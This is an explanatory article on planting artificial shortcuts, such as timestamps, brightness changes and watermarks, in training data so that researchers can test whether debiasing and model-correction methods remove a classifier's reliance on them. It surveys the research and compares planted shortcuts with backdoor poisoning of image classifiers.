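# Planting Known Shortcuts in Training Data to Test Debiasing and Model-Correction Methods

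## What a planted shortcut is and why correction methods are tested on one

A planted shortcut is a misleading clue that researchers deliberately add to a machine learning model's training data. For example, they might stamp a date in the corner of some of the photographs in one class, train a model on the altered collection, and confirm that it relies on the stamp to recognise that class. They then apply a correction method meant to end this reliance and check whether it did. Because they know what they inserted, where, and how often, they can compare the result with a known answer.

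An *artifact* is a concrete feature of the data, such as the date stamp, a band-aid in a photograph of skin, or a rise in brightness. It becomes a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training data, has no valid bearing on the task, and the model relies on it. A planted artifact can fail the last condition if the model largely ignores it. Shortcuts that arose from the way people collected the data are called *natural* shortcuts, and they are the reason researchers study planted ones.

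### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Training adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels, and the model can use any feature of the input that helps produce the match. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example in which each image contains a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on these images easily classified new ones of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the images by position rather than shape.

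At least three rules work on the training images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. People would pick shape, but nothing in the images favours it. Which rule a model learns depends partly on the model. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned to go by position, because it processes every part of an image in the same way.

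An ordinary test set cannot show which rule a model uses, because researchers make it by shuffling a collection and holding part of it back. Any correlation in the training images therefore also appears in the test images, and all three rules score well. Telling the rules apart takes images on which they disagree. For instance, randomising the size of the objects would expose a model that counts pixels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the same problem often affects the validation set, the held-out data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. A version that relies on the shortcut can therefore look like the best one until deployment.

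The best-known natural case of a shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC, a public image-recognition benchmark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made it famous in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Roughly one fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carry a watermark in the lower left corner. As *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) retells the finding, a classifier used the watermark to recognise horses and failed when the researchers removed it. The pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often bore a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the benchmark's organisers nor its participants noticed for many years.

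Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that drew crowds around 1900 by appearing to count. Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that few researchers define the Clever Hans effect formally, and treats it as the same as relying on a shortcut.

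Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example, a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could make a fair guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. The problem persists, and *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, reports that systematic checks of such datasets for Clever Hans effects remain limited.

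### Correction methods

A correction method is any procedure meant to stop a model relying on a shortcut. Some methods change the training data, either by removing examples until the artifact and the class no longer go together, or by adding counterexamples, in which the artifact and the label do not pair up as usual. Others change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They can add a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact, or minimise the error in the group of examples where the model does worst instead of the average error. A third kind edits the trained model, for instance by finding the direction in the network's internal activations that represents the artifact and suppressing it whenever the model runs. Delzer and Bender compare methods of all three kinds, including some that combine two approaches. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, builds a small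 balanced dataset and then retrains only the network's final layer on it. The baseline is the *uncorrected model*, often called "vanilla", which is trained on the altered data with no correction applied.

### What a natural shortcut leaves unknown

Testing a correction method on a natural shortcut requires knowing which examples carry the artifact, and no list exists. Searching for the artifact canFail to find it, as *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) shows with models that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead "L" on the plate to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the "L" looks larger beside a small child's hand, and a model can use the letter's size to estimate age. Pahde and colleagues found the "L" with a technique that visualises the concepts a network has learned. Spectral Relevance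 Analysis, which clusters explanations of individual predictions and looks for odd groups, missed it, so a researcher using only that technique would have thought the data clean.

How strongly the model uses the artifact is also uncertain. Measuring this requires adding the artifact to images or removing it without changing anything else, and a natural artifact has to be cut out of one picture and pasted into another. We also can't know how the model would have behaved if the artifact had never been there, because no watermark-free version of the horse collection exists. If a corrected model reaches 80% accuracy, the remaining 20% error could result from the correction or from the difficulty of the task.

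People cannot reliably find unknown shortcuts by inspecting explanations of a model's predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who were not warned of a possible shortcut could not detect the model's reliance on it with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Among those who were warned, only one kind helped, and only for visible artifacts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. Its measurements indicate that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts, though this does not establish that people can extract it.

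### What planting supplies

When researchers insert the artifact themselves, the program that inserts it can also label every altered example exactly and, if the artifact occupies part of an image, produce an exact mask of the affected pixels. Most correction methods need either these labels or these masks as input. With a natural shortcut, a poor result may be due to either the method or bad annotation. Delzer and Bender distinguished between these causes by running the methods that need labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis.

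The same program can produce matched pairs of inputs, one with the artifact and one without. Adebayo and colleagues wrote a function that adds a chosen artifact to any input, such as a hospital tag to a hand X-ray, so they could show a model the same X-ray with and without the tag. They then tested the model on inputs that lacked the artifact and that it did not assign to the artifact's class. Their score is the share of these inputs that the model moves into that class when the artifact is added. They accepted a model as relying on the artifact only if the score exceeded 0.85, and counted a model as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every artifact in the study. Applying the same idea to a whole test set gives a *clean test set*, whose examples lack the artifact, and a *poisoned test set*, in which every example has it, whatever its class.

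Planting also lets researchers adjust the correlation. PASCAL VOC came with a watermark on a fifth of its horse images, a share that researchers did not choose. A researcher who plants a watermark chooses the *poisoning rate*, the share of examples (usually within one class) that carry it, and can repeat the experiment at several rates to see where a correction method starts to fail.

Because the unaltered data still exist, researchers can also train a comparison model on them with everything else held equal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* does this, training one model on an engineered dataset and another on a clean one. In a test of a correction method, the clean model's accuracy provides a reference point. An accuracy of 90% after correction is good if the clean model gets 91%, but poor if it gets 98%. A clean model can also expose false alarms, which would otherwise be taken as evidence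 that a model uses the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction, could point to the artifact even in models that did not use it.

The price is realism, since an inserted tag may behave quite differently from anything that gets into a dataset by accident.

### Planting and backdoor attacks

Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns, and it is best known as a form of attack. In a backdoor attack, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) define it in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, an attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the whole training set, typically about 1%, and labels those examples as a class of the attacker's choosing. Adding the trigger to an input then makes the trained model predict that class. To avoid suspicion, the attacker also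 wants the model to perform about as well as before on inputs without the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated the attack by adding a small red square to a random 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and relabelling all of them as class 0.

One way to distinguish a backdoor attack from a shortcut is by the labels. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, describe Clever Hans artifacts as unintentional, whereas a backdoor attacker deliberately changes both the data and the label. Their example is a stop sign with a post-it note, labeled as a speed sign in the training data. Planted shortcuts are also deliberate, but their labels usually stay correct because they are meant to imitate an accident of data collection.

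The labels do not give a clean dividing line, though. Khaddaj and colleagues also pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, and left every label unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". This is the same procedure as planting a shortcut. They also argue that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. For example, a tennis ball already works as a trigger on ImageNet models, although nobody planted it as one.

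A planted shortcut differs from a backdoor attack in its purpose and in who knows about it. An attacker hides the trigger and wants it to keep working, while an evaluator describes the artifact in print and hopes the correction method will remove it. Someone defending against a backdoor has to find the trigger first, but in most planted tests the evaluator can give the method the labels or masks. A good result is therefore evidence that the method can remove a shortcut somebody has already found, and much weaker evidence about shortcuts nobody has found yet.

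### Early planted tests, 2017 to 2022

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, created Decoy MNIST by planting a shortcut in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a 4 by 4 pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training set, the square's shade depended on the digit y by the formula 255 − 25y, so a 0 came with a white square (255) and a 9 with a nearly black one (30). In the test set, the shade was random. Their small network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test set with ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% and 55% with Decoy MNIST. Guessing would score about 10%, so the network had also learned something about the digits. Ross and colleagues attributed this to the decoy rule not being very simple and the digits not being very complex.

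Ross and colleagues were testing a correction method. Since they knew where the squares were, they could mark those pixels as irrelevant and penalise the network during training whenever its output was sensitive to them. Test accuracy returned to the ordinary MNIST level. A variant that needs no marking trains a series of networks and penalises each new one for using whatever the previous ones used most. It recovered the baseline accuracy after a single round, although by the last round the networks had in some cases started to drift back to the squares. An appendix warns that if the validation set shares the misleading clue, validation accuracy is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. It suggests raising the penalty until it is about as large as the ordinary training loss.

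In a less famous test from the same paper, Ross and colleagues planted a shortcut in tabular data. They attached four flower measurements from the Iris dataset to breast cancer records, matching one species to each diagnosis. Accuracy averaged 92% with the flower columns in the test set and 81% without them. With a penalty on those columns, the network's accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

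Kim and colleagues, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), planted a shortcut to test an explanation method rather than a correction method. Their method, TCAV, represents a concept as a direction in a network's internal activations, called a *concept activation vector* (CAV), and scores how much that concept matters to a prediction. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replacing the correct caption with a random word with probability p. At p = 0, every cab picture had "cab" written on it, and at p = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of a wrong word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks at different noise levels and then tested them on pictures without captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on this test, so the results gave an approximate ground truth for how much each network used them.

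TCAV's scores tracked that ground truth closely. Fifty people were shown saliency maps, a more common type of explanation that highlights important pixels, for the same kind of network. They picked the more important concept 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A side result is more useful for correction methods. For cabs, the networks relied on the picture more than on the caption at every noise level, even when the caption was always right, but for cucumbers the balance shifted with the noise. A model can therefore rely mainly on other cues even when an artifact predicts the label perfectly, and its reliance on the artifact can vary between classes in the same dataset. Anyone who plants an artifact has to measure the model's reliance on it before claiming to have removed that reliance.

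In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, first circulated in 2019, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied correction on large image collections. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis to flag classes on which models showed Clever Hans behaviour, including both poisoned classes and classes whose artifacts were already in the data. They then proposed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that correct a model either during training or fine-tuning, or afterwards by adding layers that stop the artifact's signal from travelling further into the network. They tested whether these methods reduced the models' Clever Hans behaviour. Their analyses include ImageNet, a set of face photographs and the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesions.

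Pahde and colleagues later compared ClArC with the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* on ISIC skin lesion images. They used a natural artifact, band-aids, and a planted one, the text "Clever Hans", which they inserted into some of the training images of one class. Before any correction, pasting band-aids into the test images lowered the accuracy of one network, a VGG-16, from 80.1% to 71.5%. For a VGG-16 trained on the data with the planted text, adding the text to every test image lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 19.1%.

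## Choosing the artifact to insert

Most planted artifacts copy a mark or fault that a camera, scanner or recording device leaves in real data. An exception is the text "Clever Hans", which Pahde and colleagues wrote on skin images and which doesn't appear in real clinical images. Realism is only one consideration, because the artifact also determines which correction methods an evaluator can run and how hard the test is for each.

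### Recipes for the main artifacts

Several groups have used timestamps. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) overlaid one as text on ImageNet pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, to imitate digital cameras that print the time on photographs. It also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them as tench to make the models more sensitive to the timestamp, so the test somewhat resembles a backdoor attack. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) added timestamps to melanoma images from ISIC 2019. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) added them to images of diseased tissue from HyperKvasir, a collection of endoscopy pictures, to imitate the times that scanning devices print.

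Placing an artifact at random makes it harder to detect with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which, when applied to input heatmaps, finds only artifacts that stay in much the same place. The "Clever Hans" text had a random size, position and rotation in each image.

Brightening an image imitates the small differences between medical scanners. Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays from one age group, and Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues brightened CheXpert chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. For the hand X-rays, each pixel value v, which lies between 0 and 255, becomes (1 − α)v + 255α with α = 0.3, which moves it 30% of the way to white. A black pixel rises from 0 to about 77, but a pixel at 200 rises only to about 217, so contrast shrinks to 70% of its original level. A model could therefore learn to use the flatter contrast instead of the brightness.

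The next artifact is almost invisible to people. Dreyer and colleagues converted a text message into bits and wrote it over the last three bits of the eight-bit pixel values in melanoma images, or the last two for one of their three networks. Overwriting three bits changes a value by at most 7 out of 255, which makes little difference to the shade. The letters a to z all start with the same three bits in standard ASCII, and the images are 224 pixels wide, a multiple of eight, so the repeated bits line up in stripes. A network can probably learn this regular texture without decoding the message. The method comes from steganography, the craft of hiding messages, and doesn't imitate any particular accidental artifact. The closest natural equivalent is a faint fixed pattern from imaging equipment.

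For ISIC 2019, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues used a black circle like the one that appears around a lesion under a microscope. They also planted an artifact in non-image data, the PTB-XL collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each ECG records the heart's electrical activity for ten seconds through 12 leads, which measure it from different angles. In recordings from patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, they set the first second of lead II to a constant high value. This artifact, which they call static noise, resembles a fault in one recording channel and takes up only 1/120 of the recording.

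Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) based the artifacts in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* on faults that can occur when photographs are taken. Dust on the lens blocks a few pixels. Photographing one class in the morning and another in the evening shifts the hue. A different zoom or exposure alters the border of the picture, and a faulty sensor adds a faint colour pattern. They wanted to make scraped data useless for training, so they made each artifact encode the class label and tested the trained models on unaltered images.

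The same artifact had very different effects on different data. Dust cut a network's accuracy on a three-class set of chest X-rays from 93.7% to 35.8%, which is about chance. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.2% without dust in the training images and 88.1% with it. The sensor pattern, which is nearly imperceptible, cut accuracy on ImageNette to 40.4%. An artifact's visibility to people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will rely on it.

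The artifact also has to survive the training procedure. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, brightened and darkened overlapping squares in a pattern specific to each class. When these changes were mild, aggressive data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) undid their effect, and the model learned the real task. A message in the least significant bits is probably even more fragile, since any resizing or compression would scramble it.

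### Localized and unlocalized artifacts

Localized artifacts, such as a timestamp or a black circle, occupy a definite part of the image, so they come with an exact mask. Unlocalized artifacts, such as a change in brightness or a hidden message, alter the whole image, so the only correct mask covers all of it.

With a mask that covers the whole image, the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* falls on the bone or the lesion as much as on the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues tested the method with such masks. As they expected, it helped much less than on localized artifacts, because the penalty tends to push the model towards a few scattered features that may have nothing to do with the task. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues left the method out of their brightness test, which seems fairer, since a low score would only confirm that the method had no usable input.

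Methods that represent the artifact as a concept activation vector need only a yes-or-no label for each example, so they can run on both timestamps and brightness changes. Planting only brightness changes therefore favours these methods, while planting only timestamps hides the main limitation of methods that need masks.

Even an exact mask can mislead, because it marks the pixels that the program changed, which may not be the ones the model uses. With the black circle, the models in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* relied mainly on the border rather than the whole dark area, so heatmaps of the artifact overlapped poorly with the mask. Someone who judged the heatmaps by that overlap alone might call them inaccurate when the mismatch was between the mask and the model.

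### Overlap, visibility and strength

An artifact can hide evidence needed for the prediction. A timestamp across a lesion covers part of it, so accuracy may fall even in a model that does not use timestamps. Placing the text near the edge reduces this problem but makes the test easier, because a correction method can blank out that area and lose little useful information. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues warn that real artifacts can overlap medically relevant parts of an image, so blanking them out also removes relevant information.

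Two features can also overlap inside the network without overlapping in the image. For instance, colour patterns that indicate a lesion may share an internal representation with natural variation in skin tone. The timestamp on the tench images has a similar problem, because ImageNet has a class for digital clocks, and the network may represent both with the same features.

Some insertions have no visible effect. Dreyer and colleagues had each image with and without the artifact, so they could compare the direction in which the insertion changed the network's activations with the concept activation vector. On some images the two hardly matched, often because the artifact had barely altered the picture, as with a black timestamp on a dark background or extra brightness on an X-ray that was already bright. The second case is unavoidable because the brightness formula hardly changes pixels that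 are nearly white.

An image whose artifact barely shows against the background is still recorded as poisoned. The effective poisoning rate is therefore lower than the stated rate, and the artifact labels, which should be perfect, effectively contain errors. For timestamps, choosing a text colour that contrasts with the background would fix this, but it would make the images somewhat less realistic, since cameras don't always print legible timestamps.

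Most planted artifacts are either present or absent, but their strength can also vary continuously. Evtimov and colleagues use a watermark with adjustable opacity α. With pixel values scaled so that 1 is white, each pixel x under the watermark becomes α + (1 − α)x, and other pixels are unchanged. The watermark is invisible at α = 0 and completely covers the picture beneath it at α = 1. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with watermarks at α = 0.5 had less than 40% accuracy on unmarked images, compared with over 70% for a network trained on unaltered data. Their aim, like that of Müller and colleagues, was to spoil data for training, not to test correction methods.

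Varying the artifact's opacity in a correction test would show how strong the artifact must be before a corrected model reacts to it again. An artifact that is either present or absent tests only one opacity. However, a yes-or-no label no longer describes the artifact well when its opacity varies, so methods that need such labels would require a cut-off, and a faint watermark could fall on either side of it.

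The artifact's strength also complicates comparisons between networks. Dreyer and colleagues found that their three networks differed in sensitivity, so they overwrote two bits for one network and three for the others. They also adjusted the share of poisoned images in the class. These adjustments help ensure that each network learns the shortcut, but they also make the tests differ somewhat between networks.

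### Pasting, global changes, whole scenes and selection

Pasting pixels and changing a global property such as brightness both apply a fixed rule to a real image. These methods take little effort and produce matched pairs that differ only in the artifact. Their weakness is that the artifacts are too uniform. The same formula brightens every X-ray, whereas images from two real scanners would also differ in sharpness, noise and many other properties.

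Generating the whole scene lets an evaluator control other features as well as the artifact. *FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 synthetic images of 50 invented bird species, made for evaluating explanation methods. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each part has pixel-accurate annotations. For *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues made a version with ten classes, each defined by one part, while the other parts vary at random. To remove a concept, they randomised the defining part and kept the rest of the bird identical. The defining part is a valid feature, so their version tests whether a concept activation vector points in the right direction, not whether a method removes a shortcut. An evaluator could use the same tools to plant a shortcut by giving most birds of one class the same irrelevant tail.

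Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated the photorealistic scenes in *Spawrious* with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Their prompts combined a dog breed and a location with details such as fur colour, pose and time of day. Because the images sometimes didn't match part of the prompt, they captioned each image with a second model and kept only those whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog". The finished dataset has 152,064 images of four breeds against six backgrounds.

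*Spawrious* pairs dog breeds with backgrounds in two ways. In the one-to-one version, most training images of each breed show a background specific to that breed, and the rest show a background shared by all breeds. In its hardest split, the training images show bulldogs mostly in the jungle and occasionally on a beach, while the test images show them in the mountains, where most of the dachshund training images are set. In the many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear on beaches and in snow during training, and labradors and corgis in mountains and deserts, with the two groups' backgrounds swapped for the test. Pasted artifacts rarely reproduce this second pattern, in which no breed is tied to a single background.

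None of the correction methods that Lynch and colleagues tried with a ResNet-50 exceeded 70% on the hardest split. They chose the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did on them and offer no theoretical explanation for why some combinations are harder than others. The images also lack the matched pairs that pasting provides, because changing the prompt to get a new background also changes the dog. The generator may also add correlations that nobody has recorded, for instance between a breed and a way of sitting.

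SimBA, a tool for simulating brain scans, avoids the problem of pairs. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza et al., 2023) uses it to deform a template of an average brain. A deformation of the whole brain creates an individual, a local deformation represents disease, and a second local deformation, present in only some scans, is the artifact. The deformations come from a statistical model of 50 real scans. Stanley and colleagues also balanced the sizes of the individual and disease deformations across groups, because a chance difference could have given the network a second, unplanned shortcut.

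They then made three datasets of the same 2,002 simulated people. One had no artifact, one had it next to the diseased region, and one had it in the opposite hemisphere. In the latter two, the artifact appeared in 70% of scans with disease and 30% of scans without. The network detected disease more often when the artifact was present. The gap in detection rates between scans with and without the artifact was 22 percentage points larger for the nearby artifact, and 17 points larger for the distant one, than in the dataset with no artifact. Training the network until it could no longer predict the artifact reduced these increases to 12 and 5 points. Weighting the training examples differently brought both close to zero.

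The difference between 22 and 17 points is modest, given that results varied by almost 3 points between training runs. The difference after correction is larger and suggests that an artifact close to the valid evidence can be harder to remove, at least for some methods. A test with the artifact in a far corner would not detect this.

SimBA also lets researchers vary the artifact's strength. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) scaled the local deformation by a random number with a mean of 4 in a "strong bias" dataset and 2 in a "weak bias" one. The spread was 2 in both, so some scans in the weak dataset have almost no artifact, much as black timestamps are hard to see on dark photographs.

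Simulation has drawbacks too. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that choosing the brain regions takes expert knowledge, and Stanley and colleagues do not intend their simulated groups to match any real population. Simulation also gives imperfect control over the image. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which users specify how outside factors affect particular brain regions. The volumes of the targeted regions came within 0.3% to 2.66% of the intended values, but other regions were off by an average of 0.034 to 0.397 ml.

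Selection changes which images the model trains on without altering the images themselves. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) used it on two ImageNet classes, fireboats and lifeboats. Earlier work had identified the water jet as a shortcut for fireboats, but a classifier trained on the ordinary images scored at least 99.6% on held-out ones, which left little to correct. The researchers therefore strengthened the shortcut with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's representation into thousands of features, one of which responds to water jets. They kept a fireboat for training only if this feature was active, and a lifeboat only if it was inactive. This removed about a third of the training images, leaving 1,406. The test images were not filtered, so they still include fireboats without jets.

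An existing label can serve as the shortcut instead of an inserted artifact. Bender and colleagues also selected face photographs so that being male correlated with not being blond, and tissue samples so that the hospital correlated with the presence of a tumour.

Selection has the great advantage of using a real artifact. Water jets vary in size, angle and light, and they have no pasted edges. But the evaluator loses training data and has neither a mask of the jet nor a matched picture of the same boat without it. Selecting for jets may also select for other features, since boats that are spraying water may tend to be farther from the camera. The artifact labels are only as accurate as the feature used to assign them. Bender and colleagues were also testing a method that searches for shortcuts in the same set of features, so the planted shortcut was certain to be among the candidates, which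 is not guaranteed for a natural shortcut.

| Artifact | Fault it imitates | Mask available | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Camera or scanner prints the time | Exact | Methods that need masks and methods that need only labels |
| Raised brightness | Differences between scanners | Whole image only | Methods that need only labels |
| Message in the least significant bits | None directly; closest to a faint sensor pattern | Whole image only | Correction of shortcuts that people cannot see |
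| Black circle | View through a microscope | Exact, though models use mainly the border | Whether a method can locate the artifact |
| Static noise in an ECG lead | Fault in one recording channel | Exact, as one second of one lead | Methods on data other than images |
| Watermark with adjustable opacity | Copyright mark | Exact | Reaction to an artifact of increasing strength |
| Bird part (*FunnyBirds*) | None | Exact | Accuracy of concept activation vectors |
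| Generated background (*Spawrious*) | Classes photographed in different places | None supplied | Reliance on complex backgrounds |
| Deformed brain region (SimBA) | Anatomical difference between groups | By brain region | Effects of the artifact's location and strength |
| Water jet, planted by selection | Correlation already present in a photo collection | None | Methods on a real, varied feature |

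## Deciding how many training examples to alter and in which classes

After choosing an artifact, an evaluator decides how many training examples will carry it and which classes they come from. Papers usually summarize this decision as a single percentage, but its definition varies. It may be the share of one class that carries the artifact, the share of the whole training set that carries it, or the probability that an example carrying the artifact belongs to that class. Within one dataset, these figures can differ by a factor of several hundred.

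### What a rate of 1% amounts to

For *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. The collection has 25,331 images, including about 4,500 melanomas, and 80% of it went into training. If the split kept the classes in proportion, the training set had about 3,600 melanomas among roughly 20,300 images, so about 36 images, or less than 0.2% of the training set, carried a timestamp. Because only melanomas had timestamps, the timestamp predicted the class perfectly wherever it appeared.

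Bayes' rule connects the three quantities. Let p be the class's share of the training set, r the share of the class that carries the artifact, and q the share of all other examples that carry it. The artifact then appears in a share rp + q(1 − p) of the training set, and the probability of the class given the artifact is

rp / (rp + q(1 − p)).

If q is zero, this equals 1 for any r above zero, so lowering the rate within the class makes the artifact rarer but no less reliable. Adding the artifact to other classes reduces its reliability, and very few images are enough when r is small. A timestamp on 0.1% of the other ISIC images, about 17 of them, would cut the probability of melanoma given a timestamp from 100% to about 68%. At 1%, the probability would fall to 18%, the share of melanomas in the collection, and the timestamp would carry no information about whether an image shows melanoma.

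The 36 images had a large effect. A VGG-16 network scored 82% on the clean test set and 28% when every test image had a timestamp. A model that classified every image as melanoma would score about 18%. A ResNet-18 fell from 84% to 54%, and an EfficientNet-B0 fell from 87% to 55%.

For hand X-rays, Pahde and colleagues used a rate twenty times as high, brightening 20% of the images in one of five age groups (92 to 137 months). The higher rate did not produce more reliance on the shortcut. The VGG-16 fell from 78% to 50%, a smaller drop than the timestamps caused, and the other two networks dropped about as much as before. This is likely because nothing else in the skin images looks like a timestamp, whereas some unaltered X-rays from other age groups are probably bright too. That would make q effectively above zero, even though the researchers altered only one class. Altering 20% of one class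 in five also does not necessarily mean altering 4% of the training set, because the groups cover equal spans of age but may contain different numbers of children.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, give a poisoning ratio of 98%, meaning that the artifact and the label go together in 98% of all training images and the other 2% are counterexamples. The timestamp is a more reliable shortcut despite its 1% figure, because it always appears with the same label in its training data.

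Natural artifacts usually appear in more than one class. According to *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), black frames surround about 26% of malignant skin lesions and 5% of benign ones. How well a frame predicts malignancy also depends on the proportion of lesions that are malignant. If half are malignant, a lesion with a frame has an 84% probability of being malignant. If one in ten is malignant, the probability is 37%. Readers therefore need to know the class proportions as well as the share of each class that has the artifact.

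### Altering one class only

The simplest design puts the artifact in only some images of one class, as with the timestamps. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Reactive Model Correction* on a ten-class version of the synthetic *FunnyBirds* images, with 1,000 birds per class. They placed between one and ten unusual background objects in half of the class 0 images, which is 5% of the whole set.

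They also tried to ensure that the network would learn only this shortcut. Every image in the dataset had at least ten background objects, so the number of objects did not indicate the class. Classes 0 to 3 differed only in the beak, which made the background objects an easier cue for class 0 than the beak, the valid cue.

No training example contradicts the shortcut in this design, so a model can avoid errors either by relying on the shortcut or, if the valid features are good enough, by using those instead.

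### Altering one class and flipping the labels

Flipping labels makes the artifact much harder to ignore. In a two-class *FunnyBirds* set with 5,000 images per class, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to 33% of the class 0 images and relabelled those images as class 1. The birds in these images still have every feature of class 0, so a network can predict the new label only by using the box or memorising the image. The uncorrected networks learned to use the box and misclassified most class 0 birds shown with one.

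The percentage of altered images again depends on the group it is measured against. The program altered 1,650 images, which is 33% of the original class 0 and 16.5% of the whole set. After relabelling, 6,650 images are labelled 1, and about a quarter of them contain a box.

This design almost guarantees that the model will rely on the artifact, but it is less realistic, because hospital tags and watermarks do not normally come with wrong diagnoses. It is closer to a backdoor attack than to an accident of data collection. A milder way to get a similar effect is to add label noise before planting the artifact. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, adds noise to the labels at a rate of 0.2 so that the valid signal does not dominate. The inserted token then follows the noisy label, which the valid features can no longer predict perfectly.

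### A noisy correlation: watermarks on chest X-rays

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) planted an artifact that was sometimes misleading. They assigned a symbol to each of five diagnoses, such as fluid around the lungs. Two random draws settled what happened to each training X-ray:

1. With probability 0.9, the program selected the X-ray for marking.
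2. If it did, then with probability 0.9 it stamped on the symbols for all the diagnoses the patient had. Otherwise it stamped on the symbols for all the diagnoses the patient did not have.

So 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the X-rays got matching marks, 9% got misleading ones, and 10% stayed unmarked. (A patient with none of the five diagnoses has no matching symbols, so some of the 81% look unmarked too.)

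The second 0.9 equals the probability of a diagnosis given its symbol only if half the patients have that diagnosis. For any one diagnosis, 81% of the X-rays that show it carry its symbol, and so do 9% of the X-rays that don't. If one patient in ten has the diagnosis, the formula gives an X-ray with the symbol only a 50% probability of showing it. The symbol is still very informative, since without it the probability is about 2%.

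Palepu and Beam tested their models on 234 X-rays from a different collection. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the diagnosis above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On unmarked X-rays, an ordinary network trained on the marked data had an average AUC of 0.872, about the same as the 0.866 of a network trained without symbols. The AUC rose to 1.000 when the symbol was on every X-ray with the diagnosis and fell to 0.001 when it was on every X-ray without the diagnosis. The network followed the symbol almost without exception, even though 9% of its training images had misleading marks. Testing only on unmarked X-rays would not have revealed this.

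Further training on about 2,200 unmarked X-rays raised the AUC in the misleading test only from 0.001 to 0.012. Palepu and Beam compared this result with that of a CLIP model, which learns by matching each X-ray to its written radiology report. They expected the CLIP model to rely less on symbols that the reports never mention. Its AUC in the misleading test rose from 0.165 to 0.648 after the same further training.

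The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary network kept the output layer trained on the symbols, while the CLIP model got a new one before the further training. Most of the CLIP model's advantage appeared at that stage. Palepu and Beam also acknowledge that their symbols were probably more closely tied to the diagnoses than artifacts in a typical dataset are.

### Splits of 98 to 2

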